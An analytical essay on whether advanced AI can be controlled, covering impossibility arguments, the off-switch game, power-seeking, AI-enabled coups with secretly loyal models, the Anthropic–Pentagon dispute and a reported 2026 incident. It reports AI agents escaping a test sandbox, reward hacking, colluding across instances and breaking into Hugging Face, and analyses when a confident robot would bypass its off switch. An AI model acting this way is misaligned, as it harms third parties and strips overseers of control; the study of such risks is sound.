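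The weak point in Yampolskiy's argument is the claim that an adviser with our values would be of little use. A good doctor can want exactly what the patient wants and still be very useful, because the doctor knows more about medicine. A superintelligence could likewise know more than we do without having better values. The argument is effective against machines that act on an idealised version of our wishes, but less so against machines that help us with the wishes we have.

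He discusses the intermediate forms of control only briefly, saying that they trade safety against control and guarantee neither. He claims that nobody can have both "with 100% certainty". But he also allows for an equilibrium in which people give up some of a system's capability in return for some control, and writes that such a system could still be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk. This is hard to reconcile with his dismissal of partial safety, unless he means a system too weak to threaten anyone's existence.

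Yampolskiy also quotes an argument that proving one AI system safe would not bring every advanced AI under control. Somebody could copy the system, remove its safeguards and distribute the altered version, or independently build a system without safeguards. The argument is sound, but it concerns what people with access to AI might do, and it does not show that a developer would be unable to control the original system.

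How much the lack of certainty matters depends on how likely a failure is and whether people could recover from it. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing catastrophically in any year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one failure in a century is then 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 10%. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, the chance over a century is about 63%. These risks would be alarming if a single failure could end humanity, but fairly ordinary for a technology if people could repair the damage each time.

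This is roughly where Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, disagree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to break down the arguments guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. In his interview, Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that people would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a century or more, while the system modified itself and perhaps stored parts of its code elsewhere. LeCun expected developers to improve AI gradually and find countermeasures as problems appeared. He thought personal AI assistants would block manipulation by other AI systems, much as spam filters block spam, and that breakthroughs would spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

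Koçak and colleagues found that the two men agree about the present state of the technology and that both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They differ over forecasts and causes, such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. The method is limited because 76% of the conclusions in the whole collection rested on at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated and the models had to supply. It also can't determine who is right. But the comparison explains why proofs about perfect control have settled so little. LeCun never claimed that control would be perfect, and imperfect control can still be useful, as with a spam filter that lets some spam through.

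### Aguirre's three arguments

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that people who built a superintelligence would probably lose control of it, which is a stronger claim than saying they couldn't be sure of keeping control. His three arguments concern the adversarial relation between people and the system, the mismatch between them in speed and complexity, and competitive pressure.

A system that pursues goals has a reason to resist anyone who might change those goals or turn it off, so its relation to the people controlling it would be adversarial. Most engineering problems don't involve an adversary. A bridge may collapse because its engineers made a mistake, but it doesn't search for their mistakes. A superintelligence with a reason to escape would search for gaps in its containment, and would be better at searching than the people trying to contain it. They would have to close every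 gap, because it could escape through any one they missed.

In the argument from speed, the chief executive experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. The executive could regain control by requiring a signature for every important decision. But if each decision waited one day by the executive's clock, the staff would wait 50 days by theirs, and the company would lose most of its advantage in speed. The decisions would also be complex, so the executive would struggle to understand what the staff wanted signed. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre points out that an AI system consists mostly of an enormous set of numbers that nobody can interpret, and asks "how can we control something that we can neither understand nor predict?"

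People control some things they can't fully understand or predict. In Chin and colleagues' example, a shepherd manages a flock with only a rough idea of what each sheep will do. But sheep don't study the shepherd or plan around the dog, so the example is reassuring only if the AI system isn't working against its controllers. The argument from complexity is therefore much weaker when the system isn't adversarial. The argument from speed applies even to a cooperative system, because an executive with a perfectly loyal staff would still learn of their decisions too late.

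Competitive pressure gives people a reason to remove checks that might protect them. A company that makes its AI wait for human approval will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Aguirre writes that countries face the same pressure, because each fears that another will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Unlike the other two arguments, this one depends on choices that people could make differently. Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computing power used for AI, which governments could enforce because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Enforcing the caps would ease the competitive pressure, but anyone who went ahead with building such a system would still face the problems of speed and conflict.

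His concession about formally verified systems resembles the usual reply to the halting-problem argument, since both rely on people limiting themselves to systems they can prove safe. Aguirre objects that nobody in a race would accept this limit, so he doubts that the winner would hold the power for long. In *Keep the Future Human* he says the inevitable winner is "AI itself", which would own the future whether it treated people well or badly.

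This conclusion is plausible for a superintelligence built in haste with methods like today's. It is less certain as a claim about everyone who might ever build one, because it combines a fact about the machines with a prediction about politics. The phrase "for long" also allows for temporary control. A government that controlled a superintelligence for only a few months might do a great deal to its rivals in that time, so the prospect of losing control later might not persuade it to stop racing.

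### The off-switch game

In arguing from the adversarial relation, Aguirre assumes that a capable system will treat being turned off as an obstacle. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, looked for conditions under which a rational machine would leave its off switch alone. Their paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), states mathematically Russell's idea of a machine that is unsure what people want.

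The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action and wants to do whatever is best for the human, but doesn't know how good the action would be for her. It has three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the human what it plans to do and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

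Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. If the human always judges correctly, its options have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for the human: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot does best by waiting. The human will stop it exactly when its action would harm her, so her decision gives the robot information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative value. The robot needs no special rule about obedience, because keeping its off switch working helps it achieve the goal it already has.

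People make mistakes, however. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*:

value of waiting = 0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.3 × (−10) × *e* = 7 − 10*e*

If she errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 6 and the robot still prefers it. At *e* = 0.3 waiting is worth 4, the same as acting at once, and at higher error rates the robot does better by bypassing her. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

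The threshold of 0.3 is the same as the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, and this is no accident. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot should wait only while the human errs less often than it would err by acting without her. As its confidence in the action grows, the human has to be more and more reliable:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate above which acting is better |
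|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The last row gives the main objection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves prove that an AI that is certain of human preferences gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses by deferring to anyone else. A follow-up paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), likewise describes a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. The objection is especially serious for a system far more capable than people, because it would tend to be more confident than we are, often with good reason, while we would make mistakes as often as before.

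One partial answer is that a machine could know far more physics than anyone and still be unsure what people want, so it would have reason to ask. Another is that people may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as they do in the paper's own model. A robot would then have more reason to consult them about a possible catastrophe than about something minor, though this helps only if people can recognise the catastrophe when the robot describes its plan. Neither answer deals with a machine that learns about people by watching them, because its reason to defer shrinks along with its uncertainty. That would do little harm if the machine had learned correctly, but it would be dangerous if the machine were confident and mistaken.

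Gans (2018) makes a more basic criticism in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. The robot in the game has no conflict of interest with the human, because its only aim is to serve her. In his view, the game therefore shows that there is no control problem where interests coincide, which nobody had doubted. This slightly understates the result, since the game also shows that a well-meaning robot will override people if it is too sure of itself. But he is right that the game provides no method for giving a machine the aim of serving people. Brcic and Yampolskiy consider it an open question whether intelligent agents can always be interrupted, and found that the answer depends on the assumptions.

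### Would advanced agents seek power by default?

A conflict of interest could arise without anyone intending it. Many researchers believe that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Agents with a very wide range of final goals would similarly have a reason to acquire money, computing power and information. Nick Bostrom calls such things convergent instrumental goals.

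Some philosophers dispute that power is one of them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, discusses two. Gallow objected that if power means the ability to get what you want, it is useful by definition and the claim tells us nothing. Thorstad argued that several theorems said to prove the claim give no strong support to fears of catastrophe. Tarsney agreed that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory general proof, and tried to work out how much of the idea is true.

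He imagines an agent whose goals are unknown, so that any outcome is as likely as any other to be its favourite. The agent chooses whatever best serves its goals. He measures power by the range of results an agent can bring about, including gambles between outcomes. If one option leaves open everything that another does and something more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If it widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Staying in existence usually counts as a gain in power, since a destroyed agent can't affect anything.

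But real options are rarely so neatly ordered. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict the choices of such an agent. With four possible outcomes, his proof compares two options. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others. The second lets it favour any one outcome, which then has a one-half chance, while the others have one-sixth each. An agent that scores one dreaded outcome as 0 and every other outcome as 1 can expect a score of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome can expect 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. We therefore cannot say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

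The prediction is much firmer for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Tarsney argues that nearly every agent would find such power attractive unless its prospects were already excellent or the attempt required a very large sacrifice. In a world of many strong competitors, where no agent could hope for absolute power, the general tendency would be little help in predicting what an AI agent would do. His result is therefore most informative about AI systems far more capable than people, and least informative about those that are roughly our equals.

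It still falls well short of a prediction that superintelligent AI will try to seize power. Developers don't pick an AI system's goals at random, and Tarsney says it is unclear whether removing unwanted tendencies will be difficult. An agent might also be averse to power-seeking itself. And one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. In his example, each member of a group of very deferential friends ordering a pizza has absolute power over the toppings, because the others would go along with any suggestion. Still, he thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

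Gans argues that a machine that wants power might still hold back from acquiring it. His model uses Bostrom's example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips and takes over all the world's resources to do so. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other, specialised AIs. To become more powerful, the paperclip AI would have to switch on an AI that specialised in accumulating power. It would then face the same control problem that people face, because the new AI would be stronger and have different interests. The new AI would keep the resources for itself, and no paperclips would get made. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches it on. Gans finds that the paperclip AI would remain powerless and have to get resources through voluntary trade.

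The argument is ingenious, but it rests on a narrow assumption. If an AI could improve itself without becoming a different agent, or could give its creations the same goals as its own, the restraint would disappear. Gans acknowledges that the first possibility would defeat his conclusion and that he cannot rule it out. His model also requires control to be so difficult that even a superintelligence cannot manage it. If the paperclip AI could control its own creations, people would lose their protection against it.

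### Limited knowledge as a constraint

An AI that wanted power would also need to know how to get it. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, argues that a machine could not achieve much through intelligence alone. He gives the example of Archimedes, who was a genius but could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, centuries of planetary observations and the results of later experiments on light. A superintelligence would likewise begin with the knowledge of its time. To learn more about the physical world it would have to run experiments, and its intelligence would not make cells and chemicals react faster.

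Luuk puts this into a simple mathematical model. An agent works through a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction *r* are worth testing. Its intelligence, β, lies between 0 and 1 and is the probability that it identifies the best hypothesis. Otherwise it picks one at random. Its chance of choosing a productive hypothesis is therefore:

chance of success = β + (1 − β) × *r*

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is productive. An ordinary agent with β = 0.1 succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and a superintelligent one with β = 0.9 succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. The superintelligent agent is about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but never exceeds a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.

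In his simulations, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed about 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, and 9.4 units when they ran at computer speed. Compulsory approval steps slowed the most intelligent agents proportionally more, because those agents had wasted so little time to begin with. In the digital setting, the steps cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

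These results follow largely from Luuk's assumption that each test takes a fixed time, however intelligent the agent is. A real superintelligence might design one experiment that settled many questions, or find the answer in data that people had already collected. Bostrom has argued that it could infer a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk replies that even brilliant predictions need confirmation. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but did not detect it until 2012. But a machine seeking power would not need the standard of proof that physicists demand. It might also need no new science, if existing knowledge were enough to cause a catastrophe. Luuk treats that as a separate case, in which the remaining protection is to limit what the machine can do.

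He also makes an exception for purely digital activity, where a machine can test ideas at computer speed. This is a large exception, since it includes moving money and breaking into computer networks, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Here he recommends putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring several people or a physical key to authorise critical actions, so that one person deceived by the machine could not hand over control.

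Luuk argues that superintelligence alone would not guarantee that an AI could get past restrictions on its access. The AI would have to find a flaw, obtain the means to exploit it and act before people could respond, and whether it could do all this depends on the particular system it was attacking. Restrictions therefore protect people only if they install the barriers in advance, and Luuk expects commercial pressure to erode those barriers because every approval step causes delay. He accepts that if every complex system had a flaw that a superintelligence would find, restricting access would ultimately be futile and alignment would be the only protection left.

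## How far do near-term effects depend on who controls AI?

The dispute over barriers and alignment concerns machines far more capable than any that exist. People can direct and stop most current AI systems, so if the near-term proposition is right, the effects of these systems should differ markedly depending on who controls them. This is hard to test because control of a system rarely changes while everything else stays the same. The closest thing to a test came in 2026, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) began replacing one company's models on its classified networks with models from that company's rivals.

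Several parties share control over a commercial model. The developer trains it and decides what it will refuse, and the customer decides what to ask of it. A government can ban the model, buy it or try to force the developer to supply it. Disagreements among these parties show how much each can decide.

### Refusals and military use

In July 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026) reports that Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified network until Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and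 would not let a private vendor dictate how it used a tool it had bought. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he accepted the military's right to make operational decisions and that his exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. He also argued that current AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

A developer can write such a limit into a contract, but enforcing it means discovering any breach and going to court. The developer can also train the model to refuse, which works even when nobody at the company is watching. Military buyers pay attention to these refusals. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", which emerged through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

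In late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never applied to an American firm, and barred military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, he had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to provide its technology.

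Anthropic challenged two designations, made under different laws, and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models already installed in national-security systems. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law applies to a supplier's conduct regardless of its motives.

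The majority was right that a developer doesn't need a hidden way back into a model to influence its behaviour, because the developer shapes that behaviour in training. But that applies to every developer, and Lin found Claude no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. Even a complete victory would not oblige the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms, since Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its own supplier.

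The Pentagon had already chosen other suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks, according to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026). By September it was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

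Anthropic's refusal lost it the Pentagon as a customer, but it is unclear whether the refusal changed what the Pentagon could do. Several of the new suppliers say their technology will not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons either, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. If their contracts bind the Pentagon to that, it still cannot use their technology for the two disputed purposes. If the contracts require only that the use be "lawful", Congress and the courts set the limits rather than the developers.

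Most military use was never in dispute. The armed forces used Claude during the conflict with Iran and in the operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro while Anthropic's restrictions were in place. Troops use AI for planning, logistics and targeting, and the Pentagon expects the new suppliers' models to do the same kind of work. Some Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters that they considered Claude better than the alternatives and were reluctant to give it up, so the military may now have somewhat worse tools. But for most of what the Pentagon does with AI, it seems to have mattered little which company developed the model.

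### Access, training and income

A developer has more influence when few others can offer the same thing. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that can find weaknesses in computer systems and could also show hackers where to attack. It gave a preview to many companies and public and private bodies so that they could secure their systems, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. Anthropic thereby decided whose defences would improve first. An argument about contract terms had driven the government away from the company, but the White House reopened talks soon after the unveiling because Anthropic had a scarce capability. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk but described Mythos as a "separate national security moment".

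Whoever trains a model decides what it favours, and a developer can hand this power to others. Nvidia's agreement with the Pentagon centres on its Nemotron models, which are open for others to inspect and modify. A buyer who can retrain a model doesn't have to bargain with the developer over what the model refuses to do. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that openness improves safety and security. It does let outsiders look for hidden behaviour, but it also lets a new owner remove any restraint the developer built in.

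Whoever controls military contracts also decides who earns money from them. Congress had set aside a large sum for the Pentagon to spend on AI and offensive cyber operations, and Valinsky points out that Anthropic's rivals could now earn revenue that Anthropic could not. One of these rivals, Reflection, had not yet released a model. Its backers include 1789 Capital, a venture firm in which the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Anthropic estimates its losses from the blacklisting at billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has assessed. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, a record for a stock-market listing.

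A government can also decide to leave control where it is. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

- Internal controls track how models behave in training and in use, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
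- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor tests the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". The companies later agreed with officials to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company will hire its own auditor, and its board will act on the results. The strongest outside pressure comes from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, which is investigating several AI companies under existing law. The administration trusted developers to police the safety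 of their models, but it had earlier refused to let one of them limit how the military used its model.

### AI-enabled coups

In all these cases, exercising power involved many people. Judges ruled against the government, staff complained about losing a tool, and companies negotiated. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what might happen if AI replaced the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. It covers seizures of power by a small group, or even one person, including in established democracies.

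Dictators have always depended on others. An army needs soldiers, a government needs civil servants and an economy needs workers, and any of them may refuse to go along. Someone planning a coup has to win over enough of them or persuade them to stand aside. AI systems that could do all this work would need no persuading. A ruler who had relied on human allies during the coup could replace them afterwards, and strikes would lose their force. Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors:

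- **Singular loyalty.** Leaders could openly have AI systems built to obey them. In one scenario a government rushes to deploy robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule about which comes first. In some situations the robots then carry out illegal orders.
- **Secret loyalty.** A company's chief executive replaces staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the one after it, and so on, until the army buys a system that has passed every test and still serves him.
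- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a takeover.

Exclusive access to advanced AI could give a project a large advantage. If AI systems become as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a leading project could, by one estimate, run between 1 and 10 billion copies. Each copy could work around the clock, about five times as long as a person, so the project would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. A project trying to seize power might not need to defeat a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

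The proposed safeguards are meant to keep several parties able to say no. Developers should train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to insert secret loyalties. They should let independent teams test whether the systems comply and audit the models, training data and code. They should also secure their systems against even their own senior executives, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. Governments should require all this by law or as a condition of purchase, and give both the legislature and the executive enough technical expertise to oversee AI projects. They should also buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

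An obvious objection is that anyone powerful enough to attempt a coup could remove the safeguards first. The authors reply that one person can't remove them all, and that many leaders would never consider a coup unless they saw a clear opportunity. They also argue that even powerful people would support strong protections if they didn't know who would end up holding power. This last reply is the weakest, because a sitting president or chief executive knows who holds power now.

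The Pentagon's agreements with seven companies are consistent with the advice to use several suppliers, although its stated reason was to avoid depending on one vendor. The advice that developers put limits into government contracts has been less successful. In its petition for a rehearing, described in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, Anthropic argued that the appeals court had interpreted a law about hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could apply to every government contractor. If the ruling stands, other developers may hesitate to restrict how officials use the AI they supply. A plain ban on helping with a coup should still be possible, because a coup is not a lawful purpose. Cases where legality is disputed are harder, such as a third scenario in the report, in which judges under pressure allow a president to staff the executive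 branch with loyal AI.

The report acknowledges that its argument depends on AI much more capable than today's. It says such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, so a coup of this kind belongs at the far edge of the near term. The case for secret loyalties has some experimental support, since researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they can act on it. The rest of the argument consists of a mechanism and some scenarios, and the report gives no probability. One part of the mechanism is convincing. The more human work AI can do, the fewer people a controller needs to carry out their wishes, so who is in control should matter more as AI becomes more capable. If the new rulers could then stay in power indefinitely, as the report suggests, the effect would be a long-run one.

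### What 272 experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected numerical ratings of the risk from concentration of power. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks. For most questions, experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

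For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These were the five most severe risks:

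| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
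| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigation, five still exceeded 10%: the three marked 11% or 12% in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The experts apparently think it is easier to slow AI races than to spread power more widely. Mitigation cut the risk from competition by nearly 60%, but the risk from centralised power by only about 40%. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. The panel rated AI users and the wider public as most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave most responsibility for addressing the risks to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models.

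These probabilities are the opinions of AI risk specialists chosen by Saeri and colleagues. The specialists have no record of accurate forecasting, and people in their field often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Some of the specialists had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but at least one tournament counted only events that killed about 800 million people, so their estimates aren't directly comparable with these.

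The $100 billion threshold also makes the percentages less alarming than the word "catastrophic" suggests. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cost more than that each year. A one-in-five chance of a $100 billion loss is very different from a one-in-five chance of a million deaths, and the study's percentages don't distinguish between them. The researchers also didn't define "pragmatic" efforts in detail, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. They never asked whether the harm would change if someone else were in charge, so the study supports the view that concentrated power is dangerous but doesn't test the near-term proposition.

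### Slow adoption and institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect who develops AI to matter less than all this suggests. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production around electric motors. On this view, a new model has little effect until hospitals, courts and companies work out how to use it, and their rules largely determine its effect. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting control of advanced AI to a few organisations for safety reasons, partly because that would concentrate power.

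The Pentagon's experience partly supports them. It had the authority to order Claude's removal and strongly wanted it gone, yet it allowed six months for the work and had not finished by September. But an institution can speed up, as the Pentagon did when its leaders wanted new suppliers quickly. Newer AI companies say the Pentagon used to take 18 months or longer to bring a supplier onto its secret and top-secret networks, and that it took less than three months after the quarrel with Anthropic. More than 1.3 million Pentagon staff used the department's main AI platform in its first five months.

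Approving a supplier or trying out a chatbot is much easier than reorganising an army around AI, so these figures don't refute the claim that deep change takes decades. But they do suggest that slow adoption and control are largely compatible explanations. If institutions decide what AI does, whoever runs them controls a large part of the outcome, even without having built or trained anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore counts heavily against the idea that a handful of AI developers determine the near-term effects, but much less against the idea that governments and large employers do.

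### Competition as a limit on choice

A more radical objection is that it matters little who controls AI, because the competitive pressure Aguirre describes leaves whoever is in charge no freedom to choose. Saeri and colleagues add that a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the benefit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns of a race to the bottom on safety between the United States and China.

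A company's refusal to do a job has less effect when the customer can go to a competitor. Suppose eight companies could do the job and each has a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all eight refuse is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43%, so the customer will probably find a willing supplier. If only one company could do the job, the chance of a refusal would be 90%. Real companies don't decide independently. When a government punishes one company for refusing, the others become less likely to refuse, and they also stand to gain the government's contracts. A law forbidding all eight to do the job would make them more likely to refuse.

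But competitive pressure did not force Anthropic to give in. It kept its two restrictions, went to court and later raised a record sum from investors. A company with less money might have had to give in. Being able to refuse also did not give Anthropic the power to prevent the uses it objected to.

Governments have more room to choose than talk of a race implies. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has promised to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to win, while China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right about China, much of the pressure on the United States comes from its own leaders' belief that they are in a race, which different leaders might not share. The experts in the Delphi study also thought fairly modest measures would reduce the danger from competition more than almost any other danger.

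Near-term effects therefore depend only partly on who controls AI. Control considerably affects which disputed uses go ahead, who gets a powerful tool first and who is paid. It has much less effect on the ordinary work that organisations do with AI, which seems to stay much the same when one capable supplier replaces another. Developers matter most while they have something no rival can offer, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Governments matter more consistently because they can change suppliers, rewrite procedures and impose rules on every company at once. A different government could have handled the same models very differently. All of this assumes that AI systems follow their controller's instructions, which OpenAI's agents did not do when they broke into Hugging Face.

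## Can people lose control before AI surpasses them?

OpenAI could have shut its agents down on any day of the Hugging Face intrusion, but the people in charge didn't know it was happening. Neither of the two models involved was anything like the superhuman machine of the 2014 article. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which carried out most of the intrusion, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The incident is therefore evidence that loss of control is not only a long-term problem, though the strength of that evidence depends on what control was lost and for how long.

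### The intrusion at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was measuring how well the models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in a closed environment and switched off some safeguards to see the most the models could do. From 8 July 2026, agents escaped onto the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. This was a by-product of trying to pass the test, and OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as its designers intended.

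Two members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been trying to cheat because OpenAI had accidentally given them tasks with no solution, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool the automatic scorer. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it could remove non-public information from their report.

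Hugging Face, not OpenAI, caught and contained the attack. It did so without knowing who was behind it and announced the attack on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, 11 days after the agents first got out, and on 20 July linked it to the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack had begun to fade by the morning of 12 July, partly because many of the agents' test runs had simply ended.

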